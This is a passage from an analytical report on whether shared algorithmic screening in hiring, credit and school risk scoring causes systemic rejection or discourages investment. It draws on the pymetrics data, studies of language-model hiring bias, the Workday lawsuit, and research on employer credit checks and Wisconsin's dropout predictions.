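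Comparing such figures with the 44% requires converting a share of clients into a share of decisions. Suppose a vendor's clients offer 60% of the jobs an applicant could realistically get, use the vendor for half of those jobs, and follow its recommendation four times out of five. The vendor then controls 24% of the applicant's prospects. The last two inputs are guesses, and the threshold is also uncertain, since it ranged from 8% to 75% when the cost of a bad hire changed. The largest vendors are probably big enough that their size could matter in some job markets, but it's hard to be more precise.

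pymetrics, the vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied, was probably well below it for most people. Over four years, 84% of its applicants applied to only one job that it screened. People looking for work usually apply to several, so most of their other applications presumably went elsewhere.

### How often the recommendation decides

A vendor's share of decisions also depends on what employers do with its advice. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. That is plausible, but they did not see the employers' decisions. Some clients also sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of two.

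The system had more power to end an application than to secure a job. At its average rate, it would have recommended about 1,400 people per position, so the employer still had to reject nearly all of them by other means.

Recruiters have more scope to overrule the ranking when there are fewer applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time. The risk that an automated recommendation decides the outcome is therefore greatest in high-volume hiring, where the British employers said they used these tools.

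### Vendor, model and language model

Employers that use the same vendor may have very little else in common in how they screen applicants. Workday told the court that two companies had built its three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer configured the features separately. pymetrics trained separate models for each client, about one for every three positions. The client picked at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success, and the model learned to distinguish their results on a set of online games from those of random people in the pymetrics database.

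Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company, which linked 142 pairs of employers, or about 1% of all possible pairs. An applicant to two companies that used the same model would get the same score from both. Few people applied to two such companies, so shared models contributed little to the overall results.

The employers shared the measurements much more widely. Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused a person's results for any application in the next 330 days. Two employers with different models could therefore both be judging an applicant on the same poor results. In the worked example's terms, this is close to one shared test that each employer marks in its own way.

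Newer screening systems can share the same general-purpose language model. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes how Talenteria, a recruitment platform, uses OpenAI's models for at least some of its screening. Forthstar's *Automated Screening Notice* tells applicants that the company's own screening system sends a redacted version of their application to OpenAI. Someone who applies through Talenteria and also to Forthstar could face the same model twice. Two examples are too few to show how common this is, and a shared model does not guarantee the same decision, because each system can give it different instructions and criteria.

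### Four million applications to one vendor

The pymetrics data are the largest public record of how one vendor's system treated the same people at different employers. They cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. The models used the results, but not names, CVs or race, to give each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and recommended those above 0.5.

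Bommasani and colleagues first looked for racial gaps, using the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law. A position shows adverse impact if one group's recommendation rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Pymetrics passed this test when they pooled all positions. It recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had reported a similar result.

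Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps that cancel out. Suppose a vendor recommends 70% of Black and 50% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40% and 60% for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, both groups average 55%, even though the finance model fails the rule. So Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, wherever at least 30 applicants from the group had given their race.

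| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

For White applicants, 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact. These counts already allow for the false alarms expected from testing hundreds of positions. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which is the main gap in the data. Bommasani and colleagues think the true totals are higher, because they had to leave out positions with too few reports.

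In Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the same researchers go further and say that these tools "increase racial bias". The study had no record of how the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics, so it can't establish an increase. In Smith's interview, Sarah Bana, a co-author, says that the paper contains no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and that the current employees used as examples were not very diverse.

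This suggests a feedback loop that doesn't depend on people changing how much they invest. If a model favours people who play like the current staff, the new hires will play like them too, and a later model trained on those hires will favour the same kind of people. Successive models could go on choosing similar people for years without anyone becoming more or less qualified.

### Rejected everywhere

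Bommasani and colleagues then found that 10% of people who made four applications received no recommendations from pymetrics, compared with 4% of those who made ten.

To judge whether these rates are high, they calculated the rates expected if the firms' decisions were statistically independent. Suppose one person applies to firms X, Y and Z. The observed rate is how often all three firms reject the same person. The baseline is how often all three would reject if three randomly chosen people each applied to a different firm. Each firm's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so a firm that rejects nearly everyone doesn't distort the comparison.

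They ran the same comparison on data from an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021 and recorded which applications employers followed up. The companies used a mix of human and automated screening, probably with software from many vendors.

| | Number of applicants | Rejected everywhere | Expected if decisions were independent |
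|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics, 4 applications | 35,712 | 10% | about 3% |
| pymetrics, 10 applications | 522 | 4% | about 0.02% |
| 108 large firms, 4 applications | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 108 large firms, 10 applications | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The expected figures for pymetrics in this table are rough because they assume that every position rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was above their baseline for every number of applications. In the experiment with the 108 firms, the observed rates were close enough to those expected from independent decisions that the differences could be due to chance.

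About 3,600 people made four applications and got no recommendation, whereas the 4% figure in the paper's abstract, for ten applications, represents only about 21 people. The pattern across all applicants is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rate for people who apply widely is much less certain.

After four applications, the share of people rejected every time was nearly three times as large at the 108 firms as with pymetrics, because the firms followed up only about a quarter of applications while pymetrics recommended more than half. Pymetrics differed from the firms in that its rejections fell on the same people more often than its rejection rates alone would predict.

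### Shared mistakes or real differences

Rejections can pile up on the same people even if employers share no errors. In the worked example, 40% of applicants are qualified, and five strict employers each run their own independent test and accept 16% of applicants. If the employers' decisions were unrelated, 42% of people would get five rejections. Instead, 63% do, because the unqualified 60% never pass any test. The excess of 21 percentage points comes entirely from employers correctly rejecting the same unqualified people.

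The pymetrics excess could partly have the same cause. Some applicants may have suited few of the jobs they applied for. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, or of how well the models predicted success at work, so they can't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

The comparison with the 108 firms doesn't settle this, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about whom to reject. Real applicants differ much more, and separate human recruiters might well have agreed about them too. Kline and colleagues also rarely sent the same CV to two employers, so Bommasani and colleagues counted two CVs as one person if they matched on name, race, gender, age group and several other traits, even if the addresses differed.

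According to Stanford HAI's summary, the contrast suggests that market concentration matters. It may, especially since reusing game results across employers gives them a common source of error. But testing that would require screening the same real applicants through one vendor and through several unrelated ones, then later measuring who could do the job.

### Applying more widely

Because pymetrics could rerun its models, Bommasani and colleagues could see what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and had the company score them with 495 models. They got results for only 939 because the company's systems had changed over the years. Each of the 939 would have got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

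This counts against the strongest version of the worry, in which a vendor's customers all shut out the same person. It fits Hedden and Raghavan's doubt that shared algorithms exclude people completely. But nobody applies to every job, and someone whom 11% of models would recommend can easily apply only to jobs that use the other models. If each application went to a randomly chosen model, that person would have about a one-in-three chance of getting no recommendation from ten applications, and about a 6% chance of getting none from 25.

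Bommasani and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic version, which assumed that if the same model had screened two people, each might also apply to jobs screened by the other's models. This raised the average number of models that could screen each person from 1.23 to 145. When they drew applications at random from these models, people had to submit 25 applications each before fewer than 0.1% of them received no recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

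A person who keeps applying can therefore usually get past a pymetrics screen somewhere, but needs more than twice as many attempts. A recommendation also only gets the application in front of a recruiter. Because the simulation treats each person's game results as fixed, it can't be used to estimate how much training would reduce the number of applications needed, which a worker would want to know when deciding whether to train.

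### What games mean for investment

If people can't change how they play, pymetrics can't set off a low-investment trap in the usual way, because a strict rule can't make people invest less in a trait that effort doesn't affect. It is uncertain how fixed these traits are. Bana mentions a friend's remark that risk aversion looks very different in someone at the poverty line, which suggests that circumstances affect the results. But an accounting course probably doesn't improve anyone's score in a balloon-popping game.

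A screen that ignores training can still reduce the return to training. If applicants must get past the games before taking a test of real skill, training benefits only those who do, so the expected return is multiplied by the share who pass. At the average recommendation rates, the worked example's return of 40 would fall to about 23 for White applicants and 21 for Black applicants. At a position with adverse impact, the affected group's return would be at least 20% below that of the most successful group.

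If pymetrics screened only a few of the jobs a person wanted, it would have a much smaller effect on their overall incentive to train. The resulting drop in training also wouldn't confirm the models' predictions, because people would get the same scores on the games as before. The second of the three claims could therefore be true here without the third.

Under the 330-day rule, even someone who did improve at whatever the games measure would get no credit until they could play again. In principle, the same records could help show what rejected applicants do next, because people who returned after 330 days played the games again. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine this, and their access to the data ended in December 2025. Researchers would in any case learn little about studying or training from new game results, so they would have to link the applications to school, course or employment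 records.

### Language models that agree

Many newer hiring tools use language models to read CVs, and employers who buy from different vendors might hope for more varied judgements. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task to compare more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option test, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

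Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when from different developers, so a second vendor may give a less independent second opinion than an applicant would expect. This doesn't mean that progress makes screening worse, because better models make fewer mistakes overall.

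Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, come closer to measuring incentives. They gave 29 models 70,800 pairs of fictitious CVs, covering 177 occupations, and had each model choose one candidate from every pair. Every CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Twenty of the models had been further trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences, and these are the ones an employer would normally use.

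Those 20 models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, whereas human employers in past experiments gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants. The models chose disabled candidates 6% less often, a much smaller gap than in the experiments with human employers, where disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses.

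How much each credential helped is the more useful result for understanding the incentive to invest. The table shows how much each credential increased the odds of selection, calculated from the paper's estimates. The candidate in each of the last three columns differs from the candidate in the first by one characteristic.

| Improvement | White man, not disabled | Woman | Black | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
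| General skills one standard deviation higher | 21% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| One more year of work experience | 67% | 71% | 69% | 66% |
| One more year of education | 12% | 13% | 12% | 13% |

The differences for experience and education are small, and the one for Black candidates' education could be due to chance. The differences for general skills are large. For candidates who start with a 50% chance of winning, the same improvement in skills raises a non-disabled White man's chance to about 55% and a White woman's to about 58%. These models give the groups that employers have historically disfavoured more reason to build skills, which is the opposite of what a low-investment trap requires.

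One result looks more like the usual theory. CVs that listed no work experience also lacked the skill descriptions that went with the jobs, so the model had less information. Disabled candidates' odds were about 11% below those of otherwise identical candidates on these CVs, compared with 7% when experience was listed. Women's advantage shrank, and so did Black candidates', although the change for Black candidates was too small to distinguish from chance. A model seems to rely more on the group when it has less information about the person, which would matter most for people applying for a first job.

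These numbers are the best available proxy for the return to investment, but a rough one. Another language model wrote the phrases that represented general skills, aiming to convey a given level of ability. A higher return to such phrases rewards anyone who can write them, whether or not they have the skill. The models also had to choose one of two people, whereas an employer with a cutoff can reject both. The tested systems were of the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 generation, so current ones may behave differently.

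Wang and colleagues also found the same tendencies in models from different developers. All 20 of the further-trained models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The researchers compared models before and after the further training and traced most of the effect to that training, which made the models several times more sensitive to both qualifications and demographic traits. If developers train their models in similar ways, employers could end up applying similar standards without sharing a vendor or a model.

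### The same CV with different scores

A language model can also give different answers to the same input. In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International signed up for free trials of Talenteria and another recruitment platform, Manatal. It posted ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then sent the same CV to each.

Talenteria gave ten identical candidates for the legal officer job scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Two fell below 6, the cutoff Privacy International later chose for automatic rejection. Talenteria's scores for the technologist ranged from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal gave eight of the ten technologists a match of 28% and the other two a different result. When testers read the same script to Talenteria's AI interviewer for the legal officer job, the scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

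This kind of randomness weakens systemic rejection for people near the cutoff, because it can give them several chances even when every employer uses the same product. If the legal officer applied to five employers and each had an independent 20% chance of scoring the CV below 6, all five would score it below 6 only about 3 times in 10,000. Randomness would not help the technologist, who was never close to 6, and the extra chances it gives borderline applicants are hardly a good reason to want it.

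Talenteria (2026) replied that AI scores may vary somewhat and that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. The company has since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and allowed recruiters to override the score. Manatal did not reply. The test covered only two vendors and two jobs and used trial accounts, so it shows that such inconsistency occurs but not how common it is.

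The result on gaming is more worrying for investment. Privacy International had ChatGPT write a generic CV from each job description, and both platforms scored these above the human-written CVs. One ChatGPT CV still had a placeholder instead of a degree. On Talenteria, the best score for a ChatGPT CV was 3.67 points higher than the worst score for a human-written one.

Suppose, in the worked example, a free tool lets half of the unqualified people who would have failed get an unclear result instead. An unqualified person's chance of being accepted under the lenient rule rises from 20% to 60%, so the return to investment falls from 80 to 40, the same as under the strict rule. Only 40% of people then qualify whichever rule the employer uses, and the strict rule is always the better choice. To an outside observer, this would look the same as a low-investment trap, but no better outcome would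 be possible until the employer found a test that was harder to game.

### Workday and Eightfold in court

Lawsuits can force vendors to disclose information researchers can't get, and *Mobley v. Workday* has gone furthest. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software discriminates against applicants by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, under a lenient legal standard, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (June 2026) reported that the company must also face claims under California law.

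The May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* describes a feature, Candidate Skills Match, that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs allege that another tool learns which protected groups an employer disfavours and recommends them less often. If this is true, the software copies each employer's prejudice, which could spread discrimination even if no one changes how much they invest.

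More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, Workday's main arguments are that employers make the decisions, that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include ages. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

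Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from those that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been turned down everywhere. Testing whether the features raised the rejection rate would require a count of all applicants at both kinds of employer, including those who got jobs, and the filings contain no such count.

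*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a suit against another vendor of AI hiring tools, is about disclosure. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, says the case tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on reports that companies compile about consumers, covers vendors that score applicants. Mills described that question as still open in October 2026. The answer could affect investment more directly than a ruling on discrimination, because applicants who can see what a vendor has recorded about them have a better chance of working out how to improve their prospects.

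## Records of credit scoring and of school risk scores

Americans have had a legal right to see their credit files since the early 1970s, so borrowers can learn far more about how lenders judge them than job applicants can about a hiring vendor's score. Lenders also record whether each customer keeps up their payments, which is the investment that matters most in credit. Researchers can therefore use credit records to see whether people respond to shared screening, which they mostly can't do with hiring records.

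### One file for most lenders

Lenders in the United States report their customers' balances and payments to three credit bureaus: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Scoring companies turn each person's file into a score, usually between 300 and 850, and each lender sets its own minimum. FICO, the best-known scoring company, advertises that 90% of top American lenders use its scores. According to *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019), lenders rely on credit reports and scores in nearly all consumer lending to decide whom to approve and to set prices.

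Like the figures for hiring vendors, FICO's 90% counts institutions rather than decisions. But one part of the market came close to relying on a single score, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, accepted only FICO scores for many years. In July 2025 their regulator announced that lenders could also use VantageScore, a rival owned by the three bureaus. Both scores are calculated from the same bureau files, so lenders that use different scores can still share a mistake about the same person.

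Being refused a loan can help keep a poor credit record poor. Someone whom every lender turns down has no loan to repay, so they can't make the on-time payments that would raise their score. This is the problem of selective labels from the applicant's side, since the applicant has no chance to produce the missing repayment data that could prove the lenders wrong.

Credit bureaus remove a Chapter 13 bankruptcy from a person's file after seven years and a Chapter 7 bankruptcy after ten. Dobbie and colleagues compared the two groups around the seven-year mark to see what happens when part of a bad record disappears. Losing the bankruptcy flag raised credit scores by only 9 points, from an average of 594, and that gain faded. Yet after three years these borrowers' card limits had risen by $1,328, or about half, and their card balances by $781.

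This shows that shared records restrict access to credit, but not that the lenders were wrong about the risk. People whose flags had recently disappeared were still 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card over the next three years than others with similar scores. The average rate among people who had never filed for bankruptcy was 19.3%. New lenders could no longer see the flag, so their treatment of these borrowers at the time can't fully explain the extra risk. Years of refusals might have left people with lasting problems, such as low savings, but the result would be the same if these borrowers had differed from others all along.

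### When borrowers learn that lenders talk to each other

In principle, sharing records should make people more careful to repay. Suppose a borrower expects to deal with five lenders, and access to each is worth 100. A default costs the borrower 100 if the lenders keep their records to themselves, but 500 if they share records and all refuse people who have defaulted.

After a default, though, borrowers gain nothing from good behaviour until the mark disappears if all five lenders refuse them until then. A longer-lasting mark therefore gives people more reason to avoid a first default but less chance to recover from one. Dobbie and colleagues note that most negative marks last three years in Sweden, six in the UK and Canada, and fifteen in Brazil.

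A study in Guatemala separated what lenders do with shared records from how borrowers respond. In *The Supply and Demand Side Impacts of Credit Market Information*, de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2006) describe how Génesis, a large microfinance lender, connected its 39 branches to a new credit bureau in stages between March 2002 and January 2003. Génesis didn't tell its customers. When the researchers surveyed 184 of them in 2003, none knew that lenders were sharing information about them.

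In 2004 the researchers randomly chose borrowing groups in seven branches and invited them to a training session about the bureau. Nearly half of Génesis's customers couldn't read, so the trainers mostly used pictures. They explained that missing a payment to one lender could now lead others to refuse a borrower loans, and that a good record could help a borrower get loans elsewhere. About 62% of the invited groups came. The analysis mostly compares everyone who was invited with everyone who wasn't, because groups that chose to attend already had better repayment records.

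While only the lender, Génesis, knew about the bureau, the main change was in whom it lent to. Many more customers joined and many more left, and new individual borrowers paid late less often. Existing individual borrowers didn't improve, and their defaults rose slightly as their loans grew. Once borrowers learned about the bureau, they changed their own behaviour. Delinquent payments fell by 6 percentage points, according to J-PAL's *Providing Credit Information to Borrowers to Improve Repayment in Guatemala*, a summary of the version published in 2010.

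Some of that improvement came from groups dropping risky members. But the 2006 draft also looked at loans already in progress at the time of the training, whose group membership was fixed, and found 18% fewer delinquent final payments among smaller groups. So people repaid better because they had learned that more lenders would see their record. This is among the clearest evidence for the second claim, that people change their investments in response to shared screening. In this case, sharing increased investment.

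The training made no difference to repayment in "communal banks", which had upwards of 30 members. The bureau recorded only whether the whole group had repaid, so one member's effort hardly affected that member's own record. Génesis checked the bureau for fewer than 2% of repeat loans to these groups, compared with more than 60% for individuals and small groups. Repaying on time therefore earned a communal-bank member little extra from the bureau, and members behaved accordingly. (De Janvry and colleagues also point out that small groups can police their members more easily.)

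Shared records didn't help everyone. Borrowers in the trained groups took 27% more loans from other lenders, but weaker borrowers, particularly women, were more likely to lose access to credit. In the 2006 draft, less experienced customers who borrowed more elsewhere then repaid worse. The bureau thus gave people whom lenders would still accept more reason to repay, but left those expelled from their groups with little to gain from repaying. The study followed borrowers for about a year, which was too short to see whether losing access made people worse risks.

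### Thin files

Lenders learn less from a shared credit file when it contains few records. In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores measure default risk less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because of the data, such as files with few past loans, rather than the scoring formula. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in approval rates.

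Noise lowers the reward for repaying, as it lowered the reward for skill in Lundberg and Startz's model. Suppose that in the worked example thin files halve the share of qualified people who pass, from 40% to 20%, and the share of unqualified people who fail, from 80% to 40%. The return to investment halves under either rule, to 20 under the strict rule and 40 under the lenient one. Only 40% would then qualify under the lenient rule, which is too few to justify it, so only the strict rule lasts and only 20% qualify.

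Thin credit files are not a low-investment trap, because better data would help the people who have them, but a better opinion of them among lenders wouldn't help for long. The files can still stay thin if lenders refuse people they know little about, since those people then have little chance to build a credit record. A similar process occurs in Baek and Makhdoumi's model of hiring.

### When employers read the credit report

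American credit bureaus also sell reports to employers. In a 2009 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, 60% of human resources representatives said their companies checked applicants' credit, though often only for some jobs. This could create a trap with two gatekeepers, because a person with bad credit has more trouble finding a job, and without a job they can't make the payments that would repair their credit.

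In *Employer Credit Checks*, Corbae and Glover (2025) estimate the size of this problem with a model in which workers are either patient or impatient. Patient workers default less because they care more about their future access to credit. They are also willing to make an effort now to be more productive later. Employers can't see patience before hiring, but a history of repayment is a sign of it, even though debt has nothing to do with the job.

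Each month, people with jobs borrow against their pay, face an unexpected expense and decide whether to repay. The credit bureau then uses Bayes' rule to update the person's score s, which is the probability that they are patient. Leaving out discounting, employers create jobs for people with a given score until

cost of a vacancy = chance of filling it × [s × J_H + (1 − s) × J_L],

where J_H and J_L are the profits from hiring a patient and an impatient worker. A patient worker brings more profit, so employers create more jobs per applicant for people with high scores, who therefore find work faster.

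In the model, people without jobs can't borrow, so they can't improve their scores by repaying. A default lowers a score by far more than one repayment can raise it. A single default cuts the median employed worker's score from 0.86 to 0.09. A patient worker who defaults because of a large unexpected bill then looks like an impatient one.

Corbae and Glover chose ten of the model's parameters to match ten facts about the American economy, including credit card interest rates, the ratio of debt to income, the spread of earnings and the rate at which people find jobs. One of the ten was an estimate of how much faster people in financial trouble found work after states banned employer credit checks, so the model's result for those people is not an independent prediction.

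| | Patient workers | Impatient workers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of finding a job, with credit checks | 49.1% | 38.8% |
| The same, if the law bans credit checks | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, if employers could see who is patient | 52.3% | 32.2% |
| Change in average unemployment after a ban | 2 days longer | 13 days shorter |
| Wages lost after a default, per month for ten years | 1.03% | 0.49% |

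Averaged over everyone, a default costs 0.85% of wages each month for ten years, or about $25 a month for someone earning $3,000. Most patient workers lose little from the trap. It makes the median patient worker's job search one day longer than it would be if employers could see who is patient, and adds almost 13 days for those at the tenth percentile of scores. For the unluckiest 1%, the average search takes 7.4 weeks instead of 3.6.

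These are delays, and most people get out within months. Joblessness and bad credit also reinforce each other only weakly. In the model, a month out of work leaves a patient worker's score at most about 0.007 lower than a month in work would. Moving from the lowest score to the highest raises the monthly chance of finding a job by about 20 percentage points, so that loss reduces the next month's chance by only about 0.14 points. Nearly all of the harm comes from the original default.

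A ban removes the trap but makes it harder for employers to find productive workers. It also makes default slightly more common, because a bad record no longer hurts people's chances of a job offer. About 40% of people gain from the ban, including most impatient workers, and the rest lose. People just starting out gain on average, because they begin without a job and with low scores.

The size of these effects has changed a lot between versions of the paper. In Corbae and Glover's 2023 draft, the ban reduced job-finding by 1.3% for highly productive workers and raised it by 1.7% for less productive ones. In the later version, the changes are about −5% and +21%. The wage loss shrank, from 2.3% a month in a 2018 draft to 0.85%. Because the results vary this much, the model is better evidence of how the trap could work than of how big it is.

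### A trap without a self-fulfilling belief

Coate and Loury's trap can make groups that start out the same end up different. In Corbae and Glover's model, people differ in patience from the start, and the difference lasts because a patient person has only about a 0.1% chance of becoming impatient in any month. Patient workers make the effort to be productive and impatient ones don't, with or without credit checks. Banning the checks doesn't make anyone more skilled, though it changes who gets hired and how carefully people repay.

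So employers' low opinion of people with bad credit is accurate on average, and the checks don't make it true. Employers are wrong about the minority of low scorers who are patient, and better information about those people would correct the mistake. Coate and Loury's trap, by contrast, would remain even if employers knew exactly how many people are qualified.

Employers' interests also differ from those in the worked example, where all employers earn more once they leave the trap together. In Corbae and Glover's model, an employer that kept checking credit would profit by picking out the better applicants if all the others stopped. Employers would therefore break an agreement to stop checking unless the law enforced it.

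The model also depends on credit history being a real sign of productivity. Corbae and Glover infer this from a 2016 survey in which people who had fallen behind on a debt earned about 20% less than others of similar age, education and occupation. But low pay also causes missed payments. If that explains most of the gap, an employer would mainly learn from a credit report that the applicant had been badly paid.

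### What happened when employers lost the information

Dobbie and colleagues found little sign that a bankruptcy flag on a credit report affects employment or earnings. They linked bankruptcy filings to tax records for about 3.5 million people. When the flag disappeared, employment rose by about 0.2 percentage points over three years, and they could rule out a rise of more than 0.4 points in employment or 0.4% in earnings. Borrowing, by contrast, increased substantially.

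They also looked at whether a recently removed flag, which employers can no longer see, predicts job performance. People whose flags had been removed were about as likely as similar workers to be in the same job three years later. An employer that rejects people because of an old bankruptcy may therefore be wrong about them, which is a different problem from a self-fulfilling belief. Staying in a job is a crude measure of performance, though, and a bankruptcy from seven years ago may matter less than a payment missed last month.

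Corbae and Glover argue that their model is consistent with this evidence. In their simulated data, a default on the record lowers earnings by 1.8%, which is just inside the margin of error of one of Dobbie and colleagues' estimates. But Dobbie and colleagues' three-year results rule out losses as small as 0.4%. The two comparisons differ, so this doesn't refute the model, but it suggests the true wage loss may be smaller.

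The results from Sweden look very different. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, studied people who had defaulted on pawnshop loans and found that one more year of negative credit information reduced their employment by 3 percentage points and their annual wages by about $1,000. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that a bad mark does more damage in Sweden because it is unusual there. Fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a loan other than a mortgage, whereas about 21% of American households had been late on a debt.

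Eleven American states have restricted employer credit checks, which hides recent missed payments as well as old bankruptcies from employers. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, followed unemployed people who had recently struggled to pay essential bills. After a ban, they found jobs at a rate 28% higher than similar people in other states, or about seven weeks sooner for the average person. The gains appeared only among people looking for jobs that the bans covered, and those who found work kept it longer. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change for other job-seekers or for employment overall.

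Dobbie and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect from the same bans. These results are compatible if the bans mostly moved jobs from some people to others. In *No More Credit Score*, Clifford and Shoag found higher employment in neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but neighbourhoods with slightly higher scores did worse, according to a Cato Institute brief on the paper. The bans also hurt employers. In *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, Cortes, Glover and Tasci (2022) estimate that vacancies fell by 5.5% in the occupations the bans covered. Corbae and Glover's model, which they hadn't fitted to this figure, gives a short-run fall of 4.1%.

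Bans on employers' use of credit reports left some of the people they should have protected worse off. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans cut Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points and raised the rate of involuntary job loss among Black new hires by 4 points. The bans removed a Measure on which Black Americans score lower on average, but they also made employers rely more on interviews and other screening tools. Bartik and Nelson find that these tools are much noisier for Black applicants than for White ones, with errors about 60% larger.

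This can be consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that credit scores are also noisier for minorities, because the effect of losing a test depends on how good the remaining ones are. Removing a shared score therefore doesn't necessarily give applicants more reason to invest. If the alternative is an interviewer who can't tell good Black applicants from bad ones, the reward for being good could fall.

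A ban can also change which investments are worth making. Corbae and Glover used credit bureau data to check whether people repay debts less carefully when employers stop looking at their credit. After a ban, people whose credit scores were one standard deviation above average became 1.1 percentage points more likely to be behind on a debt. In their model, the average default rate rises only from 0.98% to 0.99% a month. The measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that either real borrowers care more about future employers than the model assumes, or something else changed in the states with bans.

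Clifford and Shoag found that once employers couldn't check credit, they asked for more of other qualifications, such as education and experience, which should raise the reward for getting them. None of these studies measured whether applicants then trained more, or whether people with bad credit had trained less before the bans. The credit evidence supports the second claim for repayment, but it includes almost nothing on how job skills respond.

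### Wisconsin's list of pupils at risk

Schools offer a chance to see whether a label itself changes what people do. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to predict who would graduate on time. Twice a year, schools received a list that marked each pupil's name green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023).

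Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied nearly a decade of these predictions. The system accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out. To test whether the labels affected graduation, the researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line between two risk categories. These pupils were almost the same except for their colour-coded labels, so a difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the labels.

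If a high-risk label led teachers to give up on pupils, or pupils to give up on themselves, pupils just over the threshold for the label should have graduated less often than those just under it. Perdomo and colleagues found no such drop. The higher-risk label may have raised graduation by a few per cent, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect or a small amount of harm. The label could also have harmed some pupils and helped others, with the two effects cancelling out.

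That counts against a strong self-fulfilling effect and fits the generally small effects of teachers' expectations. The Markup, the news organisation whose article Route Fifty republished, also reported that nearly three quarters of the pupils whom the system expected not to graduate on time did graduate on time, and that these false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils.

Former pupils told The Markup that the labels could still hurt. Christopher Lyons, who is Black and graduated in 2022, said the system made students of colour feel "like they automatically have less". This is evidence of how a label feels to people who learn of it, but it doesn't show that pupils studied less, and many may never have known their own label.

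How teachers used the scores is also uncertain. The department gave schools no instructions for using them, and nobody systematically recorded how schools responded, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out. A result close to zero could mean that teachers ignored the list, or that their helpful and harmful responses balanced out.

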